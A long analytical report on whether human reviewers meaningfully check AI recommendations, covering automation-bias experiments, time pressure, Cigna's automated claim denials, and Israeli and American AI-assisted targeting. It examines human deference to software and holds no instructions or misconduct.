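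On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Expected civilian deaths had the largest effect, and average trust fell to 0.47 when they were highest.

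Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that senior officers distinguish between systems. But he asked about trust in hypothetical systems, and none of the officers had to accept or reject a recommendation.

People don't always act on their stated caution. McNeill acknowledged in his email that reading messages at the wheel was not a recommended use of Autopilot. More of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the civilians. But attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed its wrong advice.

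The other experiments measured reactions to an adviser that people had only just met. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a realistic command-and-control exercise. The adviser helped to gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. Forty-one cadets worked with a humanoid robot and the other 21 with a person.

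The cadets then faced an invented war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. They chose among five options, from losing all the soldiers to losing all the civilians. Their adviser then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half changed their choice: 20 of 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of 21 with a human one. When the cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

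The dilemma had no right answer, so these changes don't count as automation bias. Because every cadet received advice, it is also unclear how many would have changed their minds if simply asked again. Tossell and colleagues' result does suggest that military training and months of practice with a robot don't make people immune to its influence, but it gives no sign that the cadets deferred more to a machine than to a person.

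### Better training or an easier test?

The West Point result supports the optimistic view that armed forces can train people to reject wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's survey partly fits this view, since the participants with the most AI background were the least likely to change their answers. But neither study tested a training course, so neither shows how well one would work. A short introduction to AI might even backfire, because people with a moderate AI background deferred most in Horowitz and Kahn's survey.

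More experience with a system doesn't necessarily help either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people did a classification task with help from a biased AI. In one of the three experiments, they kept making its errors at the same rate after the researchers took the AI away. An analyst who has worked with flawed targeting software for months might similarly learn its errors. If so, even a careful second look at the footage might not reveal the mistake.

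A sceptic could also say that the cadets did well because their test was easier than the real job. The test took a median of 12 minutes and contained ten aircraft, each with a few features to compare. Nobody had ordered the cadets to agree with the AI, and they had no long queue of other cases, a condition other experiments have studied separately.

The AI's advice was also wrong half the time, and an armed force would presumably not field targeting software that inaccurate. If steady accuracy makes people less watchful, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, the same cadets might miss more errors with a system that was right 95 times out of 100. The cadets got no feedback on the AI's performance during the ten rounds, so they had little chance to grow comfortable with it.

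Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook and colleagues, and Kahn and colleagues all asked people for their own answer before showing them the machine's, whereas an analyst with a list of targets nominated by software sees the machine's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people think before they receive AI advice could reduce overtrust, and they cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which broadly similar measures worked. If that holds for targeting, the experiments would understate how much reviewers defer if a target-recommendation system lacks this safeguard.

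The experiments also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that they could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem the machine fails to flag, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice. A reviewer who is good at rejecting wrong advice may still not notice a missing warning.

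Some differences between the laboratory and the real job could make real analysts perform better than the experiments suggest. Real analysts may know the area, have hours to study one building and be able to call a colleague who has been there. They also know that people will die if they are wrong. Even in Holbrook and colleagues' simulated task, participants were less willing to reverse an identification when they had first judged the target to be civilian. Adjusting the cadets' 8.3% by a fixed amount for the stress of war therefore wouldn't give a catch rate for a targeting cell.

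The optimistic and sceptical readings could both be true. Training may well reduce deference, but the benefit may shrink when the software is nearly always right and the analyst has hundreds of cases to check. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign serving analysts to different training, then give them all a long list of mostly correct recommendations with a few detectable errors.

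The evidence so far supports only a moderate version of the critics' claim about deference. Even people with military training sometimes accept wrong advice that they could have rejected. But when the West Point cadets had usable evidence on the screen and a few seconds to look at it, they seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one. Deference at that level would let some wrong strikes through without making approval nominal. To show that approval is nominal, critics need evidence that reviewers in war defer much more than the cadets did, or that they lack the time or information to check at all.

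## What do time pressure and long queues do to a reviewer?

The West Point cadets had a few seconds to judge each aircraft, but only ten aircraft to judge. An analyst in a targeting cell may have several minutes for each target and hundreds of targets waiting. Critics expect both short deadlines and long queues to make people stop checking and trust the software. Researchers have studied deadlines more than queues, and their results on deadlines conflict.

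### Short deadlines

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. Participants with less time relied on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), which followed up related work by Rice and Keller, suggests a reason for the improvement. Unhurried people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid. The benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

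A small experiment on planning missile strikes also found more reliance on automation under time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly MIT students, match Tomahawk missiles to missions. In one version, an order to reverse the priorities arrived with 90 seconds left. The odds of using an automatic planner more often roughly doubled (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), while the quality of the plans did not change significantly. The planner's solutions always met the basic requirements, though they were rarely the best available. Using it in a hurry was therefore sensible, and the experiment did not test whether people would catch wrong advice.

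By contrast, a luggage-screening study found no sign that time pressure made people depend more on an aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images, some with five seconds per bag and others with ten. In half the trials, participants first saw the judgment of an aid that was right 85% of the time. Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly with ten seconds and 83.7% with five.

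*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) used a similar task with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and the shorter limit never improved overall performance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, cites this work as a case where people relied less on automation when time was short.

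Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict. The earlier studies set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and its aid was only moderately reliable. Participants judged 88.3% of bags correctly by themselves and 86.3% with the aid, so they had little to gain by following it. People in a hurry may rely on a machine mainly when they can't do the task in time and think the machine can. Judging from drone footage whether a warehouse holds rockets is probably closer to that situation than spotting a gun in a suitcase.

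When time pressure makes a reviewer rely more on the software, wrong strikes can increase even if his overall accuracy improves. The careful reviewer in Case A approves 20 of 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 45 of 900 right ones, making 65 mistakes. If he agreed with the software more often when hurried, his catch rate might fall from 80% to 60% and his false-rejection rate from 5% to 2%. He would then make 58 mistakes, 40 wrong approvals and 18 wrong rejections. An experimenter who counted every mistake equally would record an improvement, although the number of wrong strikes had doubled.

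Time pressure can also produce wrong approvals even when reviewers defer to the system no more than usual. In Rieger and colleagues' experiment, participants with five seconds missed more weapons and uncovered less of the image before deciding that a bag was safe. A hurried analyst could miss the sacks of flour in the same way, even if he has little trust in the label "weapons store". Some of the extra misses may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon".

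### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues tested experts instead of students. Their 28 participants included 25 pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images and often far from the correct percentage on the rest.

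One method of DNA sequencing requires samples with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. They defined automation bias as a correct unaided answer that became wrong after the AI gave a wrong one.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.6 percentage points | 15.3 percentage points |
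| Average error, with AI | 11.7 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 percentage points | 27.8 percentage points |

The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI, a statistically significant difference, but it did not make automation bias more frequent. The errors were larger under the countdown, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe bias. With only 19 widely varying cases in each condition, though, that difference could easily be chance.

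The AI reduced the average error but did less well at the 25% threshold. Across both conditions, participants followed the AI in changing a correct answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a correct one 29 times. The 38 cases are about 7% of all 560 assessments, but that total includes assessments where the AI was right, so the catch rate can't be calculated from it. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give different answers, and nobody repeated the task without help for comparison.

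Participants with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an approval is weak evidence that he checked it independently.

### Long queues

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. But a long queue can affect even people who have enough time for each case.

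Attention tends to fade during long, dull work. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes military drone missions as often monotonous and cites a 2005 experiment by Gunn and colleagues, in which people watched for threat warnings during a simulated target-acquisition task. They became worse at detecting the warnings over a session of only 32.4 minutes. Wohleber also reports the view of the psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues that automation makes such lapses more likely, however good the display, because the operator changes from controlling a system to watching it. An analyst who has to open and approve each entry is busier than someone waiting for a warning, but the work may become almost as monotonous if nearly every entry ends in the same click.

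People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching for tools among other objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's team found that people could tell the images apart just as well when the items were rare, but were more inclined to answer that nothing was there. In a targeting cell, the rare item is a wrong recommendation. After approving 200 sound targets in a row, an analyst may need more evidence of a mistake to reject the next one than he needed at the start.

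The third problem is divided attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. When the automation had been consistently reliable, they missed many of its failures. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them. Rosbach and colleagues note that other researchers have also found automation bias in people doing a single task, perhaps because the machine's output was hard to verify. An analyst who is also answering messages and briefing a commander could face both divided attention and output that is hard to verify.

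### Cigna's claim reviews

Cigna, a large American insurer, provides a civilian example of mass approval. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Mismatches went to company doctors, who signed the denials.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds.

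Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let the patients amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. But he allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty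 to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to pay claims for cheap, common tests and to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The two sides were still taking depositions in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

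If the former employees are right, Cigna designed the process so that doctors did not check the claims. The former executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them, and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. On this account, the doctors were not showing automation bias, because they had no patient file in front of them to ignore, and a long queue had not gradually worn down a careful check.

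Nobody can tell from the 1.2 seconds how many denials were wrong, because a simple rule can correctly reject a useless test instantly. But in the case that opened ProPublica's report, an outside doctor decided seven months later that Cigna should have paid for a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a low number of appeals would not show that the denials were right. People on a target list cannot appeal before the strike.

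### Remedies and their cost in time

One remedy is to hide the software's advice until the reviewer has made a judgement. In Rieger and Manzey's first experiment, people with an aid saw its verdict before they inspected the bag, and the shorter time limit harmed performance with or without the aid. In the second, they saw the verdict after inspecting the bag, and the shorter limit harmed only people without an aid. Most people with an aid still did worse than the aid alone. The inspection limits were the same in both experiments, so showing the advice later took no extra inspection time, but it didn't save any either because people had to examine every bag themselves.

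A targeting cell would lose more speed than that, because analysts would have to study the footage of every building before seeing its score or label. Even then, they would accept some wrong advice. The pathologists and cadets gave their own answers first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the experiment on healthy meals that Holbrook and colleagues cite. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. As a group, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which suggests that busy analysts might look for ways around them.

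Explanations may still help in some tasks. Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, a study of people managing uninhabited vehicles, states that greater transparency about an aid can make people use it more accurately. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists sometimes made errors by following the AI even though they had explanations, including marks on the cells it had detected. Everyone saw the same display, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made those errors more or less common. An analyst with twenty seconds also may not have time to read an explanation.

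Managers can make errors less rare by deliberately adding wrong recommendations to the list. Wolfe's team found that short bursts of practice in which the items appeared often, with feedback on every answer, helped people keep finding them when they became rare again. The practice worked by making people more willing to report an item, which usually brings more false alarms. In a targeting cell, reviewers would reject more sound targets. They would also spend time on the planted errors. If 20 people have 14.4 minutes for each target, as in the earlier example, 50 planted errors take up 12 hours of their work. The force would also need a very reliable way to remove those 50 before anyone could strike them.

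A minimum review time deals with haste more directly. Rieger and colleagues' participants were 6.7 percentage points more accurate with ten seconds than with five, and their correct answers took an average of 4.8 seconds instead of 3.2. But those with ten seconds could answer sooner if they liked. A rule that locks the approval button for five minutes makes reviewers wait, but it doesn't ensure that they use the time to review. At Cigna, spending five minutes on each claim would have increased the work from 100 hours to 25,000, and if the doctors still had no files to read, the extra time would not have improved their decisions.

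### From the laboratory to the targeting cell

The 2023 paper *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* calls people's response to AI assistance when time is short an open question. The pathology results have not settled it. How haste affects people's deference to the machine seems to depend on the difficulty of the task and the quality of the machine, and both vary from one targeting operation to another.

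Hurried analysts will probably look at less of the evidence, partly because they have less time to do so. Participants in the luggage experiment did the same under time pressure. Any resulting increase in wrong strikes is much harder to estimate. Going from ten seconds to five leaves a novice little time to search a suitcase, but going from an hour to half an hour might make no difference to an experienced analyst if the footage is clear. The analyst could also set aside a difficult target and come back to it, which the participants in these experiments could not do.

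The effect of time pressure also depends on what happens when time runs out. The luggage experiment counted no response as a judgment that the bag was safe. Where each strike requires approval, a target that nobody has reviewed should not be struck, so a shortage of time would reduce the number of strikes without making the approvals worse. That protection weakens if commanders treat a backlog as a failure and expect the analysts to clear it.

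Lapses in vigilance and the rarity of errors are probably more serious problems in real work than in most of the deadline experiments. The luggage aid was wrong 15% of the time and the pathologists' AI was often wrong by a wide margin, so participants encountered mistakes frequently. They also worked for about an hour or less at a time, rather than through a 12-hour shift. However, military analysts can take breaks, swap tasks and ask colleagues for help.

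Armed forces could test much of this on their own staff. Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella studied 29 top Israeli Air Force commanders in 74 simulated air-defence sessions (*The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, 1998). A similar exercise with a target-recommendation system could vary queue length and deadline separately, and count the wrong targets officers approved and the right ones they rejected.

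## Did Israeli officers in Gaza review the targets that machines recommended?

The best-known evidence about real reviewers comes from Gaza. After the attack led by the Palestinian armed group Hamas on 7 October 2023, Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets there. Israeli officers have since told journalists anonymously that staff approved some recommendations after checking them for seconds. The IDF denies this and says that a human analyst always identifies the target.

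### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical sites, while Lavender concerns people. According to a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to search satellite images, intercepted communications and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the military's "target bank".

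The software produces candidate targets far faster than people did. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day during the 2021 war. His remarks appear in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call.

Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, a later investigation by the same outlets. They said the Lavender system scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the characteristics of known militants and looks for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. People familiar with the system told the Post that changing phone numbers often, or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, could raise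 a person's score. Anyone whose score passes a chosen threshold becomes a potential target.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) call the method positive-unlabelled learning. It trains software on confirmed examples, here known militants, and on people whose status is unknown. Because the training data include no confirmed civilians, someone has to check the results separately to find out how often the software is wrong.

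Lavender also doesn't locate anyone. Abraham's sources said the army linked people to their family homes and used other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, to alert officers when a marked man came home. A strike could therefore hit the wrong people even when Lavender had marked the man correctly.

### Twenty seconds for each name

According to Abraham's sources, staff at first used Lavender only as an aid. They then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists of suspected junior militants without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. The sources said the army in effect wanted officers to treat Lavender's choice as an order.

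In the one check that remained, an officer made sure that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. A senior officer identified as B. told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from providing a stamp of approval.

Several sources described the male-only check, but the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own review time. Later writers have made the figure sound more certain. A commentary in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's report on a later +972 article, gives it as the army's average.

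The 20 seconds also covered only one step. B. said a strike still depended on an assessment of expected harm to civilians. Other officers described that assessment as crude, with a fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, applied without weighing individual cases.

Checking the target's sex can catch some errors. If a militant has given his phone to his wife, the officer will hear a woman's voice. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that had passed to a son, an older brother or another man. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and ten of those 100 are women. The officer rejects the ten and hardly anybody else, so his Youden's index is about 0.10, barely better than that of the invented careless reviewer in Case B. If the army used the check as these officers describe, the approval was nominal even if officers listened carefully.

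At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people, according to B., and a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 mistakes. Neither number is a count of people killed. The error rate is also less certain than it looks. In a sample of several hundred, chance alone could move it by about three percentage points either way, and there are larger problems:

- B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. People who pass only a lower threshold are probably wrong more often, so a rate measured at one setting may not apply to all 37,000.
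- The sample reportedly tested affiliation with Hamas, which also ran a government in Gaza. A civil servant could count as a correct result without belonging to the armed wing.
- A check of someone's affiliation couldn't show who would be carrying his phone weeks later.

Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. These flaws are a reason to expect wrong recommendations, but the finding doesn't show how many of them reviewers caught.

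### The military's account

The IDF rejects the officers' description of both the software and the review. In a reply to the Guardian in April 2024, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one.

The IDF (2024) described the process more fully that June in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*. It says an analyst examines the sources behind a suggestion, consults other information where relevant and decides independently whether the object or person is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, and IDF procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. According to the IDF, a suggestion from Gospel or an entry in Lavender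 can never be the sole basis for choosing a target, however accurate the tool is.

The Israeli academics Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, and Gal Dahan give a similar account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that they call the tools "a very preliminary" part of the process, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a target room.

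Most of the IDF's account sets out what its staff must do. Some units may have ignored those rules, or a wartime order may have relaxed them, so the rules and the officers' testimony could both be genuine. The IDF and the officers do contradict each other on what Lavender does, and the evidence on that point favours the officers. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an IDF data-science centre, identified as Col. Yoav, described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people ultimately make the decisions. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture. Col. Yoav didn't call the system Lavender, but three people separately told the Post that Lavender scores people in this way.

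The later approvals may also have been weaker than they appear in the rules. Former senior officials told the Post that reports to commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a commander reading the report might not have known to question an algorithm's prediction.

### How long the checks took

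The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Their accounts of the checks in the early part of the war vary widely:

| Reported check | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours | No particular source given |
| A Lavender prediction needed one piece of human-derived intelligence to confirm it, down from two | Two people |
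| At certain times, the target only had to be male | One person |
| In some cases, soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender at all | One soldier |

The soldier said those who skipped corroboration had little training in the technology. The person who described the male-only check thought halving the intelligence work was acceptable in wartime, but complained that staff "sometimes cut all the work".

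Both the three-minute figure and B.'s 20-second figure could be accurate. Officers may have spent longer checking senior commanders and the buildings Gospel recommended than checking suspected junior militants. One officer who defended the use of Lavender told Abraham that a senior Hamas commander was worth an intelligence officer's time, but that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant. Practice may also have varied between units and from week to week.

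In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that initial reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their only source is the Post's investigation, which is weak support for the claim about time. The Post describes checks that took several minutes or hours, but it also includes a separate account of the male-only check and does not say that the earlier reports were wrong. The claim about confidence levels has better support, including what B. told Abraham about lowering the threshold.

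The two investigations agree, which makes it more likely that some officers barely checked some names. But both rely on unnamed people, and the same person may have spoken to both. Neither shows how common the practice was. There is even less evidence about Gospel. A former officer told +972 Magazine that a person goes over Gospel's targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". He did not say how long the reviews took.

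### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later reporting has added more about the scale of AI use and staffing than about how officers reviewed targets. Fortune (2025) reports that the Associated Press found the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the war. A military could use that much computing to rush through targets or to examine each one more thoroughly.

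In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published testimony from former intelligence personnel. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* reports one veteran's claim that reservists who had never served in intelligence joined the Targeting Directorate, looked for minor targets, and marked people for displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook. In this account, people were themselves choosing targets on flimsy evidence, so giving such staff more time to review Lavender's names might not have improved the lists much.

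Haaretz's witnesses also described the bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, which aimed to kill one Hamas commander. Intelligence officials expected heavy civilian casualties, so the decision went up to the chief of staff, who approved the strike. One veteran put the death toll at around 250. Commanders can knowingly accept a high death toll, so a high toll is not evidence that an approval was nominal.

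The German news site that interviewed Woodcock and Rehak reports that a new documentary, *Naza*, describes the Israeli army's targeting methods through the soldiers involved. The film won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026. Abraham is one of its two directors, so it is not a fully independent check on his earlier reporting.

### Orders, bias or lack of time?

An approval can become nominal because of individual bias, orders or quotas, lack of time, or lack of other evidence. Abraham's sources mainly describe orders. They had general permission to adopt Lavender's lists, and their superiors shouted "Bring us more targets". A member of the Targeting Directorate told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

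Trust in the software also influenced the army's protocol. B. said that staff made more checks at first and dropped them once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. He also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The grieving soldier might well have made more mistakes, so that preference isn't necessarily automation bias. The officers who relied on Lavender also knew that it made errors.

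*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews probably resulted from a combination of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. That is plausible, but none of the officers describes a colleague who saw evidence against a target and approved it anyway, which is the behaviour that would show automation bias.

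Lack of time only partly explains why the reviews were so short. If B. checked 60 names a day at 20 seconds each, the work took him 20 minutes. He must have had other duties, but the number of names alone didn't require him to stop after 20 seconds. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock. If each worked 12 hours a day and spent a tenth of that time on Lavender, they could have given all 37,000 names ten minutes each in about 17 days. Ten minutes may not be enough to establish whether someone is a militant, and the army wanted targets immediately. Still, the army seems to have decided that junior militants weren't worth more of its staff's time.

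The officers' accounts give less support to the explanation that analysts lacked other evidence. The officers told Abraham that nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence, not that they were unable to. That explanation better fits commanders who received reports without the underlying sources. If the IDF's account is accurate, none of the four causes applies, because analysts examined each target.

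### Setting a threshold as the human decision

If commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and went ahead, that decision affected far more people than any single approval. *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, a post on the American blog Outside the Beltway, has a similar claim in its subtitle: "humans made all the decisions that matter."

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have a rating above 90 and that 5% of them are not militants. A commander then lowers the threshold to 80, which adds another 10,000 people, of whom 20% are not militants. That one order puts 2,000 more wrong names on the list. An officer who reviews 50 names a day from the longer list will see about six wrong ones. Even if he catches every error, he will need most of a year to remove 2,000 of them.

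B.'s account suggests that such limits changed what the force hit. When officers lowered the threshold, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The army also limited how many civilians a strike could kill. B. said that after about a week this limit fell from 15 to five for each junior militant, which made it very hard to attack because officers could no longer bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The army then raised the limit again. His own 20-second check seems to have had far less effect.

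Under this argument, people remain responsible, because a commander who accepts a known error rate can't blame the software for the errors he expected. On this reading, commanders in Gaza knowingly gave up choosing individual targets in exchange for speed, which undermines the idea that machines took over because tired officers deferred to them.

But whoever sets a threshold decides which kind of person the army may attack, without having to consider any particular man. "Everyone rated above 80" resembles "tanks of this model", which would not count as a selected target group under the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. So commanders could have made a real decision about the list while the individual approvals, which the critics had always questioned, remained nominal.

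A commander can also set a threshold without understanding what he is choosing. In the invented example, the error rate is 20% among the people he has just added, but if he looks only at the whole list, he sees a rise from 5% to 12.5%. Abraham's sources describe one test of accuracy, and none of them mentions another after officers lowered the threshold. If nobody measured the new error rate, the officers did not know what rate they were accepting.

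The seniority of the people making these choices is also unclear. One source told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 targets to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had dropped. He said this made sense to him at the time but seemed a serious decision in retrospect, and that such decisions were not made at high levels. This episode doesn't fit well with Kahn and colleagues' description of commanders applying established rules of engagement.

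The IDF can't easily defend itself by citing an accepted error rate, because that would contradict two of its own statements. It says its procedures forbid strikes on whole categories without an individual assessment, and it denies that Lavender predicts who is a militant.

### Records that could settle the dispute

The quickest way to test the 20-second claim would be to check the software's logs, if the IDF kept them. They could show when an analyst opened each name, which sources he consulted and when he approved or rejected it. Investigators would have to match the logs to strikes, because the army never attacked many of the people Lavender marked. They would also need to account for work done outside the program, such as a phone call to another unit. A long interval between opening and approving a name would be weak evidence of a careful review, because the analyst may have been away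 from his desk.

Written orders would help explain a short review. An order from October 2023 that let officers adopt Lavender's lists would support Abraham's account, and dated records of each change to the threshold would show who changed it and what error rate they expected. The files from the original accuracy test would show what counted as a correct result. If no such order existed and the logs showed that analysts approved names in seconds with contrary evidence open in front of them, automation bias would be a much better explanation.

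Investigators could not calculate a catch rate from these records without reliable information about who the marked people were, including those whom analysts rejected. The military's casualty files may not provide that information. TRT Haber relays a claim by +972 that when the army killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, every wrong approval would appear correct in the files, and investigators would have to identify the dead from hospital records, families and other sources outside the targeting system.

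## How much human review has the pace of American AI-assisted strikes allowed?

One Israeli officer said how many seconds he spent on each name in Gaza, but the public evidence on American strikes mostly covers how many targets the force hit and how much work its software saved. The only substantial evidence about review itself is an American officer's estimate of how fast he could approve targets and unnamed officials' accounts of how reviewers missed a school in Iran.

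### From detection to a strike plan

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two kinds of software that Project Maven has produced. Its computer-vision algorithms, trained on drone footage and other images, detect objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir, combines those detections with radar, satellite and text data.

The platform also handles many of the steps between detection and approval. In a demonstration described by Newsmax, it turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, compared the available weapons and aircraft, and gave a commander several options. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

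In the warehouse example, the officer who has to approve the strike could have a nearly finished plan on his screen, including the aircraft and the bomb, even if no one had opened the drone footage and noticed the flour.

### Forty-five seconds for each approval

In 2024, before the Iran war, Probasco, a co-author of *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the output of a targeting operation that had employed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

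If the output was the same, the staff time behind each target fell by about 99%. Checking may have fallen by less, because many of the 2,000 may have spent their days copying coordinates between systems or chasing files, work that software can take over without making anyone's judgement worse. The corps also developed its methods in exercises, where approving a wrong target doesn't kill anyone.

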